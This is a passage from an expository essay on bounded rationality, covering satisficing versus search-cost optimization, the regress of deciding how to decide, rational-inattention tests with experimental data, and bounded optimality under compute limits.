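| $1 (c = 0.0002) | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 cent (c = 0.000002) | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Each time the search cost falls by a factor of 100, the buyer looks at ten times as many cars, and his threshold rises towards the best deal on the market. A satisficer's threshold would stay at 0.80. The buyer's threshold changes because he chooses it to maximize his score minus the cost of looking.

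The difference matters if the best-scoring options are bad in a way the score leaves out. Suppose the top 1 percent of deals are stolen cars, and the buyer's score counts only price and condition. With a threshold of 0.80 he accepts the top 20 percent of deals, so 5 percent of the cars he would accept are stolen. With a threshold of 0.98 he accepts the top 2 percent, and half of those are stolen. With a threshold of 0.998 every car he would accept is stolen. Although he never looks for a stolen car, his chance of buying one rises solely because the cost of a look falls.

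A satisficer with a threshold of 0.80 buys a stolen car 5 percent of the time, whatever the cost per look. It is safer than the maximizer when that cost is low, but the 5 percent figure doesn't cover a satisficer that delegates the search to a maximizer.

### Simon's house seller

Simon gave a similar example in 1955, with a man selling a house. The man regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon considered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller never has both at once, and that extra money above a certain price may matter so little that a scale with only two values is a good approximation.

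This does not explain where the $15,000 comes from. In an appendix, Simon worked out the minimum price to accept for a seller who maximizes the expected sale price. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the man must sell within five days. On the last day he has to accept any offer, which will average $15,000, so on the fourth day he should refuse anything below $15,000. The same reasoning, worked backwards, gives minimums of $16,250 on the third day, about $16,950 on the second and about $17,400 on the first. Each minimum equals what he can expect to get if he refuses that day's offer. The car buyer's threshold has the same property, which is why the second and last columns of the table match.

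Once the seller has his price, he only needs to compare each offer with it. But Simon observed that to calculate the price, the seller needs virtually complete information about the offers he might receive on every later day. Simon thought a real seller would use a cruder method, starting with a high price, watching what people offered and adjusting the price until someone met it, "without ever making probability calculations".

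Both sellers lower their prices as the days pass, so an observer could easily confuse them. But the calculating seller could write down his schedule of prices before the first offer arrives, while Simon's seller lowers his price because the offers disappoint him. This difference disappears if the calculating seller doesn't know the range of offers in advance, because then a run of poor offers should make him more pessimistic too.

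Simon also described responding to failure by looking for new options instead of lowering the standard. He gave students and friends a problem about running a hot-dog stand whose profit depended heavily on an event whose probability they couldn't calculate. They were very reluctant to stay within the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones. He called organisms that mostly widen their search when they fail more persistent than those that mostly lower their aspirations.

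If the organism could measure the value of its options and the cost of finding them on a single scale, there would be an optimal degree of persistence. But Simon doubted that people have such a scale. In his Nobel lecture, he recalled seeing the problem in Milwaukee in the 1930s, when he studied a recreation program run by the school board and the public works department. According to economics textbooks, the two managers should have divided the budget so that the last dollar spent on maintenance did as much good as the last dollar spent on supervising play. Instead, they argued continually. Nobody could measure the good either dollar did, and the managers disagreed about what a playground was for. One saw it as a green space in a gray city, and the other saw it as a place for children to play together with adult help.

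In the same lecture Simon allowed that, in the long run, an aspiration level that keeps adapting might be equivalent to optimal search with the cost counted. The car market shows what this would take. Suppose a dealer who buys many cars raises his threshold by four small steps whenever a car meets it and lowers it by one step whenever a car doesn't. The threshold settles where the rises and falls balance:

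4 × (1 − v) = 1 × v, so v = 0.80

This is the optimal threshold at $100 a look, and the dealer has found it without calculating. But if the cost of a look falls to $1, his threshold stays near 0.80, because his rule doesn't take the cost into account. To reach the new optimum of 0.98, he would have to make each increase in the threshold 49 times as large as each decrease. The equivalence holds only if something, such as the experience of going broke, adjusts the size of the steps to the cost of looking.

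### Gigerenzer's objections

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls the calculating buyer's approach optimization under constraints, and he thinks economists who call it "bounded rationality" misrepresent Simon. In *Striking a Blow for Sanity in Theories of Rationality* (2004), published in a memorial volume, he recalls Simon remarking, half in anger, that he had considered suing the people who used his term this way.

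Gigerenzer mainly objects that the constraints make the agent need more knowledge. A fully rational buyer who already knows every car on the market only has to pick the highest-scoring one. A buyer with search costs must know how the scores of cars he hasn't seen are distributed, what each look will cost, and how to work out from these when to stop. Gigerenzer cites Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996) for the point that this is a new kind of omniscience, since the buyer must foresee the benefits and costs of further search. Even the economist Thomas Sargent, who supported the approach, found it ironic that the more bounded economists made the people in their models, the smarter the economists had to be.

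A mistake in this knowledge can be expensive. Suppose the buyer expects scores from 0 to 1 and sets his threshold at 0.80, but no car in his town scores above 0.78. If he never revises his beliefs, he will keep paying $100 a look forever. With the right beliefs, he would have set his threshold at 0.60. A satisficer in Simon's style, who lowers his standard after enough disappointment, would get a car. Gigerenzer makes the general point that optimizing is a mathematical procedure whose result is only as good as its assumptions.

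Gigerenzer also tells a story about a company that wants a robot to catch balls. One team of engineers programs it to calculate where the ball will land from measurements of distance, speed, angle, wind and spin. While the robot stands in the field calculating, the ball drops behind it. Some of the engineers then propose a robot that makes the best use of limited time, but its formula is even more complicated, so it stands there longer. Gigerenzer explains that people catch a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, which requires no prediction.

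The story is a little unfair to the second team, because a competent designer would account for the time needed to compute the formula and do much of the work beforehand, as Russell and Wefald did. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that a player works out such a formula while the ball is in the air.

For many problems no usable formula exists. Nobody knows the optimal strategy for chess or Go, and the number of steps needed to apply the rules of probability to interdependent variables grows exponentially with the number of variables. Gigerenzer (2024) adds in *The rationality wars* that many approximations to such calculations are intractable too. He distinguishes these cases from uncertainty, where an agent can't even list what might happen, as when a company introduces a new product. He points out that Savage himself thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply expected utility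 theory to either kind of problem. Savage meant the theory for small worlds, in which the agent knows every possible future state and every consequence of its actions. The car market with scores from 0 to 1 is a small world, but a real car market isn't, because rust can be concealed and sellers can lie.

The last objection, which recalls the twitching robot, is that a model with enough adjustable quantities can fit any behavior. The car buyer's behavior can be fitted with just one, the cost of a look, c. If he stops at 0.50, c must have been 0.125, and if he stops at 0.98, it must have been 0.0002. Every stopping point between 0 and 1 is optimal for some c. Gigerenzer therefore separates fitting a model to existing data from predicting new data. He cites a 2014 review of 50 years of evidence on utility functions, in which Daniel Friedman and other economists concluded that the functions predicted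 poorly or not at all beyond the data they were fitted to.

His 2024 essay includes a story from the philosopher John Searle, who tried to persuade a friend at the Pentagon that the bombing of North Vietnam was a mistake. The friend drew two curves on a blackboard and explained that the enemy would have to give up where they crossed, because the benefit of resisting would then equal the harm of being bombed. The North Vietnamese went on fighting until the American forces left in 1973. Moving the curves afterward would make the theory fit, since the North Vietnamese may have valued resistance more, but it would not have helped the Pentagon.

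As with the traveler and the smaller type, the objection has less force when the cost is fixed in advance. Suppose we estimate c at 0.02 from the buyer's earlier purchases, and he then moves to a city where deals range from 0 to 2. If he maximizes, he should hold out for about 1.72 and will look at about seven cars on average, compared with fewer than two if he satisfices at 0.80.

Gigerenzer's case is also about people. A program can compute the threshold in one line of code if its designer sets the search cost c and its options come from a list with a known distribution, but chess remains intractable for both programs and people.

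### How long to think about how long to think

An agent that counts the cost of thinking faces a further difficulty, because deciding how much to think also takes thought. Suppose the buyer normally looks at three cars and takes the best. At $100 a look, this leaves him with 0.75 − 0.06, or 0.69. Calculating the threshold would raise this to 0.80, a gain worth $550, so he should do the calculation if it costs less than that. But he can only learn the size of the gain by doing the calculation. If he tries to estimate the gain first, he must decide how much effort to put into the estimate, and so on without end.

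This is one reason to take seriously Savage's suspicion that allowing for the cost of thinking leads to paradox. Another is his example of a digit of π, about which a perfect reasoner could never be uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Good proposed in 1983 that you imagine an accomplice who knows the digit but gives you only a partial description of it. You can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without contradicting yourself. This removes the contradiction by changing what you are uncertain about, but it does not address the regress.

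Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes the regress as a series of decision problems. Suppose someone is deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the first problem, the options are sums of money. The second adds ways of deliberating about the sum, such as making a spreadsheet. The third adds ways of choosing how to deliberate, and each problem seems incomplete for the same reason as the one before it. Thorstad thinks a solution should identify the problem the person really faces, show that it has a rational answer, and explain how a person with limited abilities could plausibly be facing it.

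The economist Barton Lipman gave a formal answer in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). It seems inconsistent to explain limited rationality by assuming that an agent chooses the best decision procedure, because an agent that could do that would hardly be limited. The same complaint applies if the agent instead chooses a procedure for choosing procedures. Lipman therefore extended the sequence of problems past every finite level. After all the finitely numbered problems comes one that contains them all, then another above that, and so on. He showed that this process, properly interpreted, leads to a model of all the options as the agent perceives them, including every way the agent could refine its perceptions. The regress ends there because nothing remains to be added, and the agent takes the option it perceives as best.

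The result shows that economists can describe a limited agent as choosing optimally without contradicting themselves, but it doesn't give the car buyer a way to find his stopping point. The agent still maximizes at the top level, where it takes whatever it ranks highest, and its limits lie in what it perceives.

Thorstad doubts that such a model describes anyone. Each added level makes the problem take much more computation to solve and soon adds little benefit, so a problem with infinitely many levels bears little resemblance to the one a bounded person faces. He also objects to how models like Lipman's judge actions. In these models, an action is rational if it follows from the best option in the final problem, so if that option is to satisfice, whatever the satisficer ends up doing is rational.

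His example is a person who wants a conference hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She turns down an excellent room at $100 with a generous rewards program because it is six miles away, then books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Satisficing may have been a sensible way to choose, but in most versions of the story she had more reason to book the first room, and she would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that when deliberating takes more effort than it is worth, it is rational to be irrational, which Thorstad finds uncomfortably close to a paradox.

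He prefers to keep the levels separate, so that a good way of deciding can lead to a bad decision without either judgment canceling the other. Likewise, the car buyer's habit of looking at three cars may be a poor way to search, even if the afternoon he spends thinking about whether to change it is worthwhile and the car he buys is a bargain.

In practice, agents escape the regress by not deliberating at every level. The regress stops only an agent that must justify every step before taking the first. The Othello program never evaluated whether its rule for valuing searches was worth using, because Russell and Wefald had settled that before the game. A person can likewise act on a habit that nobody has justified.

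### Leaving the optimization to the theorist

Some psychologists have the theorist do the optimizing instead of the agent. Thomas Griffiths holds that rational metareasoning may be even more valuable for understanding people than for building machines. A person has one brain with a fixed capacity, and Griffiths proposes to work out the best use of that capacity and compare it with what people do. In 2020 he and Falk Lieder set out a method for this called resource-rational analysis. The theorist specifies the goal, the procedures a mind could run and how much computation each would take, then finds the procedure that best balances the result against the computation. If people behave differently, the theorist revises the assumptions about their minds or surroundings and tries again.

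In this account, someone who has learned to turn down any car below 0.80 makes one comparison per car, without optimizing or calculating a square root. The theorist's calculation shows why 0.80 is a good threshold, and evolution, experience or advice explains how the person came by it.

This answers the complaint about the ball-catching robot. It also brings the two camps close together, because Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, likewise describe people as using simple rules that suit their surroundings. One of their rules for choosing between two things is to stop looking for information at the first reason that favors either one. The rule doesn't compute costs or benefits. A resource-rational theorist could accept it and would try to show that it is the best rule available to a mind with certain limits. Unlike economists who claim only that people behave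 as if they optimized, this theorist proposes a definite mental procedure, which experimenters can check against both how people search and what they choose.

The buyer doesn't need to know how the scores are spread or what each look costs, but the theorist does in order to say that 0.80 is best. The theorist has more time than the buyer and can collect data on a thousand cars. But when nobody can list what might happen, the theorist is no better off than the buyer, and Gigerenzer's point about uncertainty still holds.

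The problem also remains intractable, because a mind could run an enormous number of procedures. The theorist has to compare a manageable selection, such as all fixed thresholds and all fixed numbers of looks, and report the best. Simon counted this as satisficing in his Nobel lecture. He said that decision makers can satisfice by finding either a satisfactory solution for a realistic world or the optimal solution for a simplified one, and that neither approach is better in general. He also teased economists for insisting that businessmen maximize while being content themselves with theories that were good enough.

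The free parameters are the weakest point, because the theorist now chooses the list of procedures as well as the costs and may revise both when the data don't fit. A man who looks at three cars and buys the best is far from optimal if he could have used a threshold. The theorist can count his choice as optimal by assuming that remembering a threshold takes too much effort. To tell whether this assumption is a discovery about memory or an excuse, we can test whether the same cost of remembering predicts how he searches for an apartment.

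How mild the behavior is also depends on whether the person who calculates is separate from the person who acts. Suppose an uncle who knows some algebra tells his nephew to buy the first car that scores at least 0.80. The nephew follows this advice for years, and he still stops at 0.80 when the cars move online and looking at one costs $1. He is a satisficer in Simon's sense. If the uncle learns of the change and recalculates, he will tell his nephew to hold out for 0.98. Half the cars the nephew buys will then be stolen, even though he still only compares each car's score with a number.

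## Testing whether people maximize utility minus a thinking cost

Wherever the car buyer stopped, some cost of looking made his choice optimal. So the possibility of refuting "utility minus thinking cost" depends on how freely the theorist may choose the cost. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass let the cost take almost any form. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean made the idea testable by adding one restriction, that the cost of paying attention must not change when the rewards do.

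### Players who choose programs

In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Pass analyze games in which each player chooses a computer program to play for them. The program takes in what the player knows and produces a move. Each program has a complexity, a number that can represent its running time, memory use, length or the difficulty of finding it. A player's payoff depends on everyone's moves and on the complexity of everyone's programs.

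The combined utility, which subtracts c for each computation, is a special case. The payoff could instead drop only when a program misses a deadline, or depend on how a rival's program performs. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) gives the example of a quiz show like *Jeopardy*, where a contestant who thinks longer is more likely to be right, but someone faster may buzz first.

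In one of their games, a player sees a large odd number and must say whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation were free, the player should always work out the answer. Suppose instead that the number has 31 digits and that any program able to test it costs $2 to run. About one in 35 odd numbers of that size is prime, so a program that always answers "not prime" is usually right, but each mistake costs $1,000.

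| Program | Average winnings | Cost of running it | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the number and answer | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| Always answer "not prime" | −$26.63 | $0.00 | −$26.63 |
| Always decline | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |

Declining is the maximizing choice. It may look like modesty, but if a right answer earned $10, the same player would test every number.

One problem with the calculation is that, for any particular number, some very short program prints the right answer at once. If the number is prime, the program that prints "prime" earns $2 with nothing deducted for computation, but a player who could tell that this was the best program would already know the answer. This is Savage's problem with the digit of π. Halpern and Pass avoid it by having the player choose a program before seeing the number.

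*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) instead lets the player give some probability to mathematically impossible states, such as one in which 91 is prime. The player can then be unsure about arithmetic and still calculate an expected utility.

Subtracting a thinking cost from utility also extends Howard's value of information. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1 million, and its combination is 40 binary digits long. Someone offers to reveal the first 20. The usual calculation gives this offer no value, because the digits provide no information about the secret. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, so they are valuable to anyone for whom each try takes time or effort.

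The 2014 framework assumes that players can work out which program is best at no computational cost, which avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. Halpern and Pass think this assumption suits players with long experience of a game.

### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

Subtracting a penalty for computation from players' payoffs can also leave a game with no Nash equilibrium. Game theorists usually predict play by looking for such an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Without the penalty, every game with finitely many players and moves has one if players can choose their moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

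Now suppose randomizing takes effort that lowers a player's payoff by 0.1. Against an opponent who chooses evenly at random, always playing rock yields 0 on average, while randomizing yields −0.1, so the player should always play rock. The opponent should then always play paper, the first player should switch to scissors, and so on without end. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomizing before the penalty and therefore better after it, so neither player would randomize in an equilibrium. But no pair of fixed moves is stable, so the game has no equilibrium, however small the penalty.

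Halpern and Pass prove that if randomizing carries no penalty, an equilibrium exists again under certain technical conditions. They don't consider the lack of an equilibrium a flaw in their theory, because people find it difficult to act randomly, and championship rock-paper-scissors players clearly don't choose evenly, since nobody can gain an edge that way. Even with the penalty, if both players randomize evenly, neither can gain more than 0.1 by switching, so their strategies are nearly stable. But we can no longer use the theory to predict exactly what two maximizers will do.

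### Biases as thrift

Halpern and Pass use costs of this kind to explain behavior that looks irrational, such as the first-impressions bias, the tendency to give early evidence too much weight. Suppose a reader wants to guess which of two companies will win a lawsuit. Each article points to the winner 70 percent of the time. A correct guess is worth 1, and reading an article costs 0.03. After costs, her guess is worth 0.67 if she reads one article, 0.694 if she reads three, and 0.687 if she reads five. If she fixes the number in advance, she should read three and ignore everything published afterwards.

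The same reasoning explains how two people at the same trial can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose each stops listening once the evidence for one side leads by two items. One starts with a lead of one item for guilt, the other with a lead of one item for innocence. The first witness supports the prosecution, and the next two support the defense. The first listener reaches a lead of two for guilt after the first witness and stops listening. The second is then level, keeps listening, and reaches a lead of two for innocence after the third witness.

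Halpern and Pass also explain why people cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Under standard theory, they should always defect if both know the number of rounds. Nothing follows the last round, so both defect in it, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In experiments, people often cooperate throughout.

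Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns an extra 2 but requires counting the rounds. If payoffs lose 10 percent of their value each round, an extra 2 in round 50 is worth only about 0.01 at the start, so counting isn't worthwhile if its memory cost is slightly higher than that. Neither player can then do better than tit for tat when the other is using it.

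They offer similar accounts of two other habits. Tennis professionals switch the side they serve to more often than they would by chance. Randomizing well may take concentration, but an opponent also needs concentration to spot the pattern, so a rough mixture may be good enough. People also tend to stick with what they have, which a cost of switching would explain.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the last explanation is too easy to give: for any strategy a program can carry out, a theorist can set the costs so that it is the best choice whatever the other players do. Suppose someone plays rock every time. If that program is free and every other program costs 3, always playing rock maximizes the net payoff, since changing moves can gain at most 2. This has the same problem as the history-based utility function, except that the arbitrary part is now in the cost.

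Defenders of the hypothesis reply that people keep using strategies they know are not the best, because changing is a bother. That is probably true, but a test would need evidence of the bother besides the behavior it explains.

Halpern and Pass's account of cooperation is easier to test because an experimenter can change the cost of counting rounds and check whether behavior changes. They suggest showing players a counter with the number of rounds left. If counting deters players from defecting at the end, the counter should change how they play.

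### A cost that cannot depend on the reward

Economists found another test, which changes the rewards and leaves the cost alone. It came from the study of attention. In 2003 Christopher Sims proposed measuring how much attention people pay by how much information they take in, as defined in Shannon's theory. The measure starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty as a number:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

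Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible states of the world. When two states are equally likely, H is 0.693. When one has a probability of 75 percent, H is 0.562. A person who looks at a screen and goes from an even chance to 75 percent certainty has therefore taken in 0.131 units of information. Economists have used this measure both to set a fixed limit on attention and to define a cost of κ per unit. Shannon's measure ignores what is at stake, as Howard had complained, but this is not a problem here because the measure determines only the cost, and the utility accounts for the stakes.

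Models in which people choose what to learn so as to maximize expected utility minus the cost of information are models of rational inattention. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, wanted a test that would not depend on Shannon's formula or any other. They published the final version in 2015. In their general model, a person facing a set of options A chooses a way of paying attention, π, to maximize:

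G(A, π) − K(π)

G is the expected payoff when the person pays attention in that way and then chooses as well as possible. K is the cost of that attention. It can be any function of what the person learns, and it can be infinite for attention the person is incapable of, but it can't depend on how much the answer is worth.

The experimenter knows the rewards and the probability of each state, and records how often the person chooses each action in each state. This is enough to calculate how likely each state was, given that the person chose action a:

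γₐ(ω) = μ(ω) P(a|ω) / P(a)

Here ω is a state, μ(ω) is its prior probability, P(a|ω) is how often the person chooses a in that state, and P(a) is how often they choose a overall. Caplin and Dean treat γₐ as the person's belief about the state when they choose a.

Their condition called no improving action switches concerns a single decision problem. For every action a that the person sometimes chooses, and every other available action b:

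Σ γₐ(ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ γₐ(ω) u(b, ω)

Here u(a, ω) is the utility of action a in state ω, and the sums run over all states. In words, a person must not be able to do better on average by choosing b whenever they would have chosen a.

The other condition, no improving attention cycles, compares several decision problems. If π₁ is the attention the person paid in problem A₁, π₂ the attention in A₂, and so on, then:

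G(A₁, π₁) + G(A₂, π₂) + … + G(Aₙ, πₙ) ≥ G(A₁, π₂) + G(A₂, π₃) + … + G(Aₙ, π₁)

A person who maximizes payoff minus the cost of attention cannot raise their total payoff by reallocating the same attention among the problems. Reallocating it leaves the total cost unchanged, so any gain in payoff would mean they had not been maximizing.

### How each condition can fail

Suppose a screen is equally likely to show mostly red or mostly blue balls, and a person must say which. Wrong answers pay nothing. Ben's figures in the table come from Caplin and Dean's example.

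| Person and problem | Pay for a correct "red" | Pay for a correct "blue" | Share correct on red screens | Share correct on blue screens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | 30% | 40% | 3.50 |
| Ben, problem 1 | 10 | 20 | 67% | 67% | 10.00 |
| Ben, problem 2 | 10 | 10 | 75% | 75% | 7.50 |
| Cara, problem 1 | 10 | 20 | 75% | 75% | 11.25 |
| Cara, problem 2 | 10 | 10 | 67% | 67% | 6.67 |

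Ann fails the condition on action switches. She says "red" on 30 percent of red screens and 60 percent of blue ones, so the screen is red only a third of the time when she says "red". Those answers earn her 3.33 on average, and switching them to "blue" would earn 6.67. The cost of attention can't explain this, because she could give the opposite answer without looking any harder.

Ben makes good use of what he sees, but he looks harder at the problem that pays less. Call the extra cost of being 75 percent accurate rather than 67 percent accurate D. In problem 1, greater accuracy would have earned him another 1.25, and he declined it, so D must be at least 1.25. In problem 2, he chose the greater accuracy for only another 0.83, so D must also be at most 0.83, which is impossible. The condition on attention cycles rules out Ben's choices directly, because his payoffs add up to 17.50 but would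 add up to 17.92 if he swapped his attention between the problems.

Cara passes both conditions. Her choices also show that D lies between 0.83 and 1.25, so an experimenter can learn something about the cost of thinking without assuming a formula for it.

A maximizer must satisfy both conditions. Caplin and Dean also proved the converse, that if someone's choices satisfy both, some cost function K makes those choices optimal. The two conditions are therefore all that the general model implies about such choices.

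Under Halpern and Pass's framework, a theorist could still explain Ben's choices as maximizing utility minus a thinking cost, by assuming that careful looking costs him more when "blue" pays 20. This might even be true, if large rewards make him nervous. Caplin and Dean's model doesn't let the cost of looking depend on the reward, so Ben's choices can refute it.

### Counting colored balls for money

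Caplin and Dean tested their conditions in simple experiments and found that people adjusted their attention as the theory predicts. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, then ran four experiments with students at New York University and Columbia. Each trial showed 100 red and blue balls, and the student chose among options whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. The students had no time limit and could have counted the balls, though very few did. They also had to stay until everyone had finished, so they couldn't leave earlier by rushing. Any mistakes therefore reflected how much effort they were willing to make.

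| Experiment | Students | What changed between problems | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Whether a third option was available | Chance of $20 |
| 2 | 52 | How much a correct answer paid | Chance of $40 |
| 3 | 54 | How likely each state was beforehand | $10 |
| 4 | 23 | How many states were possible | $10 |

In the first two experiments, students earned points that each raised their chance of winning the prize by one percentage point. Dean and Neligh did this because expected utility rises in proportion to the probability of a prize, but not necessarily in proportion to money.

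Experiment 1 tested whether students adjusted their attention at all. The screen had either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. A safe option paid 50 points either way, and a second option paid a little less than 50 with 49 red balls and a little more with 51. Few students had much reason to look closely. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This made looking worthwhile. Students who looked and found 51 red balls knew that the second option was best. When there were 51 red balls, the share choosing the second option rose from 28 to 56 percent.

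If attention were fixed, adding an option could not make people choose an existing option more often. The result therefore counts against theories in which people have fixed, imperfect information and choose as well as they can with it, or in which their tastes vary at random. The effect was statistically significant for 39 percent of the students individually.

Experiment 2 varied the reward for a correct answer, which was 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. The screen again had 49 or 51 red balls, and each student answered 50 questions at each reward level. In this design, the condition on action switches requires only that students answer "49" at least as often when there are 49 red balls as when there are 51. The condition on attention cycles requires that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. Average accuracy rose from 67 percent at 5 points to 75 percent at 95 points.

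When the students were analyzed individually, 81 percent showed no significant violation of either condition. Another 17 percent violated only the condition on attention cycles, and 2 percent violated only the condition on action switches. These results support the theory, but the test was lenient. Dean and Neligh call the setting "admittedly undemanding", and they counted only violations too large to attribute to chance. With 50 answers per level, a student could miss a condition by a few points and still pass.

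Some failures may come from thinking costs that changed during the session. Students were more accurate in their first block of questions than later, and when Dean and Neligh dropped that block, the share with no significant violation rose to 88 percent. A student who got tired could show the same pattern as Ben simply because the large rewards came last.

In Experiment 3, the prior probability of one state rose in steps from 50 to 85 percent. Only the condition on action switches applies here, because the general model doesn't specify how costs change with prior beliefs. No student significantly violated this condition when the prior probability was 50 percent, 2 percent of students did at 60 and at 75 percent, and 11 percent did at 85 percent. The students did not simply ignore the prior odds, an error psychologists have often reported.

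### The cost functions that failed

The general model did well, but its most popular version did not. If attention reduces utility by κ per unit of Shannon information, doubling the reward for a correct answer should square the odds of giving one. In Experiment 2, accuracy was 67 percent for a reward of 5 points, or odds of about 2 to 1. For a reward of 95 points, 19 times as large, the odds should have been about 2¹⁹ to 1, or roughly half a million to one, but they were 3 to 1.

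Averages exaggerate this failure, because a group of people with different thinking costs responds to rewards more gradually than any one of them. But Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individuals. They used each student's accuracy at one reward level to predict their accuracy at a higher one. In 66 of 221 comparisons, students were significantly less accurate than predicted, and in 8 they were significantly more accurate.

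Experiment 4 exposed a different fault in the Shannon cost. Students had to say whether the number of red balls was above or below a cutoff near 50. Each extra ball away from 50 raised the chance of a correct answer by about 3 percentage points. With a Shannon cost, they should have made mistakes equally often with 51 red balls and with 60, because the payoffs were the same. This fault may be specific to balls, since an earlier version of the experiment used letters, where no two states look more alike than any others, and found no systematic violation.

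Dean and Neligh then fitted other cost functions. One raises the amount of information to a power, σ, before multiplying by the cost parameter. The best-fitting σ in Experiment 2 was 4.23, so taking in twice as much information costs about 19 times as much. Another replaces Shannon's formula for uncertainty with a more flexible one. Adding a cost for telling similar states apart accounted for the mistakes near 50. When they fitted Experiments 2 and 4 together, the best models combined this added cost with one of the other two changes, and fitted far better than Shannon's cost even after a penalty for their extra parameters. Dean and Neligh (2023) reached the same overall conclusions in the published version, which has the same title.

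A better fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, since these functions were chosen after Shannon's had failed. σ also varied with the task, from 4.23 in Experiment 2 to 0.94 in Experiment 4, and was 2.98 for both together. The cost measured in one experiment could not have been used to predict the results of the other with much precision, although both used the same kind of screen.

### What a change in stakes reveals

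Dean and Neligh's experiments can distinguish a maximizer who counts the cost of thinking from some other kinds of agent only because they varied the stakes. With one reward level, the condition on attention cycles would have nothing to compare. Any student who made sensible use of what they saw would pass, because a theorist could always find a cost of thinking that made their accuracy optimal.

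Varying the stakes isn't enough to show maximizing if the behavior doesn't change. A satisficer who looks at the screen until she is 70 percent sure and then answers, whatever the reward, satisfies both conditions because her accuracy never falls as the reward rises. A theorist can describe her as a maximizer for whom any more attention has infinite cost. Dean and Neligh similarly note that satisficing can be optimal for a suitable cost of information. The evidence for maximizing in Experiment 2 is therefore the rise in accuracy from 67 to 75 percent, which a fixed standard would not produce.

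Accuracy rose with reward on average, but the students differed greatly. Some were right about half the time whether the reward was 5 or 95 points, and some were nearly always right at both. Others became much more accurate when the reward was larger, and only these clearly traded effort against reward. The rest could be satisficers with low or high standards, or maximizers whose thinking costs happened to produce the same pattern.

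Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A student who is reliably less accurate when the prize is 95 points than when it is 5 is not maximizing payoff minus a fixed cost of attention, whatever that cost is. But the student might still be maximizing something else, such as a payoff that includes embarrassment at losing a large prize.

Even for a clear maximizer like Cara, the data measure the cost of attention only at accuracy levels she has reached. They show that going from 67 to 75 percent accuracy costs her between 0.83 and 1.25, but not what 99 percent would cost. A student who stays at 60 percent accuracy whatever the chance of winning $40 might stay there however large the prize, or might count the balls one by one for $40,000.

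## A hard compute budget compared with a price on computation

A large enough reward can outweigh a price on computation, but not a compute budget, so a budget looks like the safer way to restrain an agent. For a prize of $40,000, a student in Dean and Neligh's experiments might have counted every ball on the screen, but no prize could have made that possible if the screen had gone dark after two seconds.

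### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian built a fixed limit into their definition of rationality. They took a machine M and a set of environments E that it might face, and asked which program a designer should install:

best program = the program l, among all those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens in the world when machine M runs program l, averaged over the environments E. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program with the highest V for its machine. For example, only a finite number of programs fit in the memory of an 8-megabyte computer that plays tournament chess, so at least one of them has the highest V, though nobody knows which.

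Under Good's Type II rationality, finding the best deliberation for each decision can itself take a lot of computation. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by comparing whole programs. If a program spends time managing its own thinking, it acts later, and V reflects the delay.

V depends only on the history of the world, so it has no term for processor time. The machine's speed and memory limit computation, and a program gains nothing by leaving either unused. In Russell and Subramanian's account, the utility function defines the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it.

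### Sorting mail against the clock

Their example is a machine that sorts letters into bins by zip code. The right bin is worth 1, the wrong bin 0, and a reject bin something in between. The program runs one or more neural networks on an image of the address, and the slower networks are more accurate. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

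The best program depends on how time matters. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three procedures:

| Procedure | Running time | Value of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the deadline is known, the best program is the most valuable procedure that finishes in time. With six seconds available, this is the medium procedure. If there is no deadline but every second has a cost c, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is the procedure with the highest value after subtracting c for each second it runs.

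If the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in order can help. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, and the machine runs the quick procedure and then the medium one. With probability 0.5 the deadline falls between the second and seventh seconds, when only the quick answer is ready. With probability 0.3 it falls later, when the medium answer is ready too. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running only the slow procedure has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

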